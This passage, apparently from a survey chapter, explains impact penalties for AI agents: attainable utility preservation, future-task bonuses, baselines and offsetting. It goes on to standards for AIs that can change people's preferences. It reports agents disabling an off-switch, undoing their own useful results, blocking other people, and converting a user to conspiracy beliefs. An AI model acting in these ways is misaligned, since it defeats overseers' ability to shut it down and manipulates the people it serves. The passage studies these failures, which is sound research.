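The measure has a gap in the library example because it tracks what the robot can still bring about, which may differ a lot from what the visitors can do. A robot that keeps the key can reopen the entrance in a step or two, so locking it makes few states much harder to reach. With a discount factor of 1, the penalty would be zero unless the description of each state included who had managed to visit.

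Exact calculation also quickly becomes impossible, because it compares every pair of states. A room described by ten yes-or-no facts has 1,024 states and about a million pairs. With 30 facts there are about a billion billion pairs.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra reward functions and charges it for changing how well it could do at them:

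$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Here *Q*<sub>i</sub>(*s*, *a*) is the most future reward the agent could collect under extra reward function *i* after taking action *a*, and ∅ means doing nothing. Suppose there are two extra reward functions, each with a value of 10 if the agent does nothing. If an action would change these values to 4 and 12, the sizes of the changes add up to 8, and dividing by 20 gives 0.4. With λ at 0.67, the penalty for the action is 0.27.

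The extra goals don't have to resemble anything the designer wants. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, and five were enough to make an agent avoid side effects in their small grids. They think this works because an agent that can achieve one goal can usually achieve many others, so preserving its ability to achieve random goals tends to preserve its ability to achieve the ones people care about.

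The experiments also show how large the penalty can get before the agent stops finishing the task. Reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could achieve nothing else afterwards and all its *Q*<sub>i</sub> values fell to zero. The fraction in the formula therefore equalled 1, and the reward for finishing was 1 − λ. At the default weight of λ = 0.67, the agent still received 0.33. When λ was above 1, the reward was negative and the agent never finished the task.

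The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that expects to be switched off could disable the switch and keep abilities it was about to lose. A penalty for losses alone would not discourage this. In one of five tests, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalized for all changes left it alone. The full method passed all five tests, and an ordinary agent passed two. However, the successful agents had perfect models of their surroundings, and a version that learned without a model also disabled the switch. As Krakovna and colleagues point out, penalizing every change can also discourage an agent from improving things.

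### Future tasks

The third measure came from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. They reasoned that side effects matter because someone may want the agent to do something else afterwards, so they paid the agent for staying able to do it:

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s)=\beta\,D(s)\sum_i F(i)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big]$$

*F*(*i*) is the probability that the next task will be task *i*, and *N*<sub>i</sub>(*s*) is the number of steps the agent would need to complete that task from state *s*. The weight β sets the importance of future tasks, and *D*(*s*) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. Each task is to reach some state, and all states are equally likely to be the goal.

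An agent with this bonus is rewarded for keeping every option open, including options that other people are about to use up. The researchers tested this in a grid with a conveyor-belt restaurant. A person would eat the sushi when it reached the end of the belt, ruling out any future task involving it, so the agent took it away. To stop this, they compared the agent with an imaginary one that had done nothing, and replaced *N*<sub>i</sub>(*s*) with the larger of the two agents' step counts. If the idle agent could never complete a task because the sushi was gone, the real agent got no bonus for saving the sushi.

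These are the average numbers of unwanted acts per episode:

| Extra reward | Sushi taken | Vases broken | Boxes stuck (one box) | Boxes stuck (two boxes) | Boxes stuck (three boxes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no comparison | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, compared with inaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
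| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method ran out of memory with three boxes. The neural network could handle three but still left about one stuck per episode. In deterministic environments, the version with a comparison gives an agent the same incentives as relative reachability.

### Charges for language-model agents

These methods are still mostly limited to small grids. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) explains that they require an agent to observe the whole state of its surroundings, which an agent on the open internet can't do. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that developers mostly look for side effects in other ways when language models use software tools. They test risky actions on simulated tools, or run a separate program that limits the agent's permissions or blocks actions that are hard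 to reverse.

A penalty for one particular harm is easier to apply. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied language-model agents that do favors for one team that could harm another, absent team. Penalizing favors that hurt the absent team cut the rate of harm among risky favors from 43.9% to 24.1%. But the agents also granted fewer favors, 70.5% instead of 77.5%, and the success rate of the teams that asked for help fell by the same amount. Automatic reports of the errors a change had caused seemed to help agents carry out favors more safely while still granting them.

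Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted attainable utility preservation to these agents. Instead of calculating what the agent could still achieve, they ask several overseers, such as smaller language models, to score each possible action. The charge is the total difference between an action's scores and those of a cautious default action. They also adjust the weight after each step:

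$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta\,(\ell_t-\alpha)$$

Here ℓ<sub>t</sub> is the harm just observed (from 0 to 1), α is the rate of harm the designer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment.

Suppose the library accepts a locked entrance on 5% of days, starts with no charge, and sets η to 0.02. Each locked day adds 0.019 to the charge per visit, and each open day subtracts 0.001. The robot locks the entrance for six days, which brings the charge to 0.114 and makes locking unprofitable. It then leaves the entrance open until the charge falls below 0.1, when it locks the entrance again. From then on it locks the entrance one day in 20, which is the 5% the library accepts.

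Overman and Bayati tested the method on a text adventure game in which some choices are unethical. One language model played, five smaller ones acted as overseers, and the default was the choice with the fewest violations. These are averages over ten runs of 100 steps:

| Target rate of avoidable violations | Actual rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the default | 0% | 35.0 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
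| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No charge | 21.5% | 54.0 |

With a 15% target, the player earned about as much as it did with no penalty and committed about 40% fewer violations. The method controls a long-run average, so it suits frequent small harms better than rare disasters, as its designers acknowledge. It also requires a safe default action and somebody to notice each harm.

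### Three baselines

A charge depends on what the designer compares the world with. Researchers have mainly considered the starting state, a world in which the agent never acted, and a world in which the agent stops acting now. In the library, the robot starts work in an empty room before opening time, and part of its job is to fetch books from the basement. The baselines give it different reasons to act:

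| Baseline | Keep visitors out | Take back a book it has delivered | Reopen an entrance it has locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting state | Yes | Yes | No |
| A world in which it never acted | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inaction from the current step | No | No | No |

The library wants "no", "no" and "yes", and none of the three provides this.

### A starting state is a template

Penalizing an agent for every departure from the starting state gives it more reward when the world stays as it was. The penalty is therefore a second match score, with the starting state as its template. Like any score based on the state of the world, it rewards the agent for stopping other people from changing things.

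If the library's robot loses 0.11 point for each person whose presence differs from the starting state, it loses 22 points when 200 visitors walk in. Locking the entrance avoids that loss and still earns the robot 20 points for silence. The penalty was meant to cancel the reward for barring visitors, but it raises that reward from 20 points to 42.

Krakovna and colleagues observed this in the sushi restaurant. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 out of 1, since it usually left the dish alone. With a starting-state baseline, agents using either relative reachability or attainable utility took the dish every time and scored 0. With either inaction baseline, agents scored close to 1. In a similar test by Turner and colleagues, an agent with a starting-state baseline went out of its way to block a moving pallet.

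### Undoing the task

If the penalty compares the world with one in which the robot never acted, the robot loses no points for visitors, because they would have come anyway. But the good effects of its work also count as changes. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for bringing a reader a book and loses 0.2 points for every minute the book is out of the basement. With an hour left in the day, it would lose 12 points by leaving the book with the reader. It scores better by taking the book back after a minute, when it loses only 0.2 points and keeps 9.8.

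Researchers call this offsetting. Krakovna and colleagues tested it with a vase that would fall off a conveyor belt and break. The agent earned 50 points for taking the vase off the belt. Without a penalty, it nearly always took the vase off and left it off the belt. With a penalty based on discounted relative reachability and the never-acted baseline, it took the vase off, collected the reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break.

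Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removes the reason for offsetting, because the agent is penalized only once for each change. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) considered the same three baselines and chose this one, penalizing only changes that make things worse.

Penalizing an agent only once for each effect creates its own problem. An agent that drops a vase from a tall building receives no penalty at first, because the vase is still intact, and none when it breaks, because by then doing nothing would not save it. Designers can fix this by predicting the later effects of each action and penalizing the agent for them immediately. But after receiving the penalty, the agent has no reason to prevent the damage. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase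 unless the agent closes the door behind it. The agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, and the penalty is the same whether or not it then closes the door.

Similarly, once the robot has locked the entrance, doing nothing means leaving it locked. The robot receives a penalty for the 200 lost visits when it locks the entrance, and unlocking it later doesn't cancel that penalty. If the penalty applies to every change, as in attainable utility preservation, unlocking the entrance could add a penalty as large as the one for locking it.

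Good offsetting, such as closing the door, undoes a by-product of the task, while bad offsetting undoes the result that someone wanted. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using the never-acted baseline and having the task reward distinguish the two, by rewarding the agent for every moment the vase is intact. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that many tasks have no clear finished state, and that an agent rewarded for every later moment has a reason to resist being switched off. This reward also scores how well states match a description, so the agent would gain by keeping everybody else away from the vase.

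### When doing nothing is not safe

Both inaction baselines rely on inaction being a sensible comparison. If a car's driving software does nothing on a motorway, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018 that software compared with that crash would receive no penalty for spilling the passenger's coffee. A better default would be to follow the road, but the designer would have to write a new default for each kind of task. Inaction is also a poor comparison in the library if the robot is parked in the doorway, because it keeps people out by staying there.

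Lindner and colleagues add that in many places small actions have large and unpredictable effects. If the robot delays one reader by a few seconds, it may change whom that reader meets and what they both do for the rest of the day. An agent that could predict these effects would find that every action changes a great deal. A high penalty would then stop it from acting at all, while a low one would fail to prevent real harm. To avoid both problems, the measure has to distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, which is the judgment that general measures were supposed to make unnecessary.

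Chance causes a similar difficulty. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person who knocks over a vase on 10% of visits to a room. The agent should not interfere when the person is going to break the vase, and should not break it on the other visits. The right comparison is with what the person would have done on that particular visit, but outside a simulation nobody can rerun the visit to find out.

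### When the agent can change what people want

So far the library has decided what the reading room should be like. Suppose instead that the template is "the room is as its readers like it", and the match score comes from asking them. The robot can then raise the score by changing the room to suit the readers or, like the recommenders described earlier, by changing their tastes.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyze this problem. They let θ stand for everything about a person that affects how they judge events, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function *R*<sub>θ</sub>, and the AI's actions can change θ. The total reward is then

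$$U=\sum_t R_{\theta}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

and somebody has to decide which θ should judge each step.

Their main example is Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob at first values each showing at −100. Once he is a conspiracy theorist, he values it at +100. The AI can also do nothing, which has him return to his original views. No policy is best by both sets of preferences. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for choosing between them:

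| Standard | Preferences that judge each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at that step | Rewards converting Bob if the AI has at least three steps |
| Final | Those the person ends up with | Rewards converting Bob even in a single step |
| Initial | Those the person started with | Holds people to old preferences after they change their minds |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives the AI no credit for helping people improve on that course |
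| Constrained | Those at that step, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Blocks influence that people want, such as teaching |
| Myopic | Those at that step, with no regard for later steps | Permits influence with an immediate payoff, such as clickbait |
| Privileged | One set that the designer declares correct | Somebody has to decide which set is correct |
| Unambiguous | Every set the person could come to have, none of which may rate the result worse than inaction | Often permits only inaction |

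Under the real-time standard, three showings earn −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while doing nothing earns 0. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a person who has two possible sets of preferences and can't return to the first after switching to the second. If the long-run average reward is higher after the switch, an AI that plans far enough ahead will always cause it. Under the final standard, converted Bob judges all three showings, including the one he hated, so the total is 300.

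The initial standard can lead an AI to change someone, even though excluding later preferences seems to remove the reason for influence. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would dislike being one. An assistant that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although he now rates each step at −10. The natural-shifts standard leads to the same result, because without the assistant Derek would have kept wanting to be a poet.

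The constrained and unambiguous standards prevent these results, but they are very restrictive. In Bob's case, the unambiguous standard allows only inaction, because unconverted Bob objects to everything else. It would allow some teaching if the pupil approved of it both before and after, but would forbid it if even one of the pupil's possible selves disagreed.

These examples show that each standard can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people. More data about people wouldn't settle which standard is right, since Carroll and colleagues already assume perfect knowledge of Bob's preferences and how they change. They also point out that the influence can seem good in a different story with the same numbers. For instance, the numbers would fit a child who hates piano practice at first and later loves it. A formula that contains only the numbers must give the same result for Bob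 and the child.

Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. Developers don't seem to have found such a theory either. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) finds that alignment methods still aim at a fixed set of values or at whatever the user currently seems to prefer.

### Can people consent to being changed?

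An obvious reply is to ask people whether they want their preferences changed. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that a system should respect people's preferences about their own preferences. For example, one of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. They propose that a recommender should tell users how a recommendation is likely to change them and ask permission first, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content.

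This improves on the constrained standard, which would forbid anyone from helping with the mushrooms. It also improves on penalties that treat some natural course of change as safe, such as the one Carroll, Dragan and colleagues gave their recommender. Ashton and Franklin object that these penalties ignore whether the user welcomes the change. In the library, a reader could ask the robot to help her get used to working without music, and the robot could do so without trying to change everybody else.

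Requiring consent protects Bob at first, because he would refuse. It protects Derek less, because he would gladly agree to become a poet and later regret it. He might change his mind if the assistant could convincingly describe that regret, but the assistant would have to predict accurately how he would feel as a poet, which he has never been.

The harder problem is that an AI can also influence what people consent to. Ashton and Franklin admit this, though they expect preferences about preferences to be more stable than ordinary ones. Suppose the AI first uses one step to make Bob curious about hidden truths, a change he neither likes nor dislikes, and he then agrees to see conspiracy content. The four steps earn 0 − 100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the consent rule has only delayed his conversion by one step.

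The designer could require consent to the curiosity as well, but then the AI could influence Bob's willingness to give that consent. Wherever the designer stops adding consent requirements, somebody's view has to be final. If it is Bob's view before he met the AI, the rule is a form of the initial standard, and he can't easily change his mind. If it is his view afterwards, the rule is a form of the final standard. If it is a view the designer thinks Bob ought to hold, the rule is a form of the privileged standard. Consent is useful, especially if someone other than the AI asks for it before the AI can influence the answer, but the designer still has to choose between the eight standards.

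Looking at what caused a change in values may help in some cases. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI should follow changes that come from careful thought and might ignore those that don't. However, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that some changes involve no new information or better reasoning, so there is no reason to think the later values are better informed.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting influence instead. It compares how a person's preferences develop with the AI and under a reference policy, then caps both the total difference and the change in any one step. This would prevent a sudden conversion like Bob's. Unlike a penalty, however, a cap does not discourage influence below the limit. If the robot scores higher when more readers want silence, it has a reason to increase their share. With 40% of readers wanting silence and a cap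 of 5 percentage points, it could raise the share to 45%.

The cap also needs a baseline. *Constructive Alignment* suggests that the right baseline in education may be a human tutor. If an AI raises a pupil's interest in history by 20 points, it has used 20 points of its allowance compared with no teaching, but none compared with a tutor who would have had the same effect.
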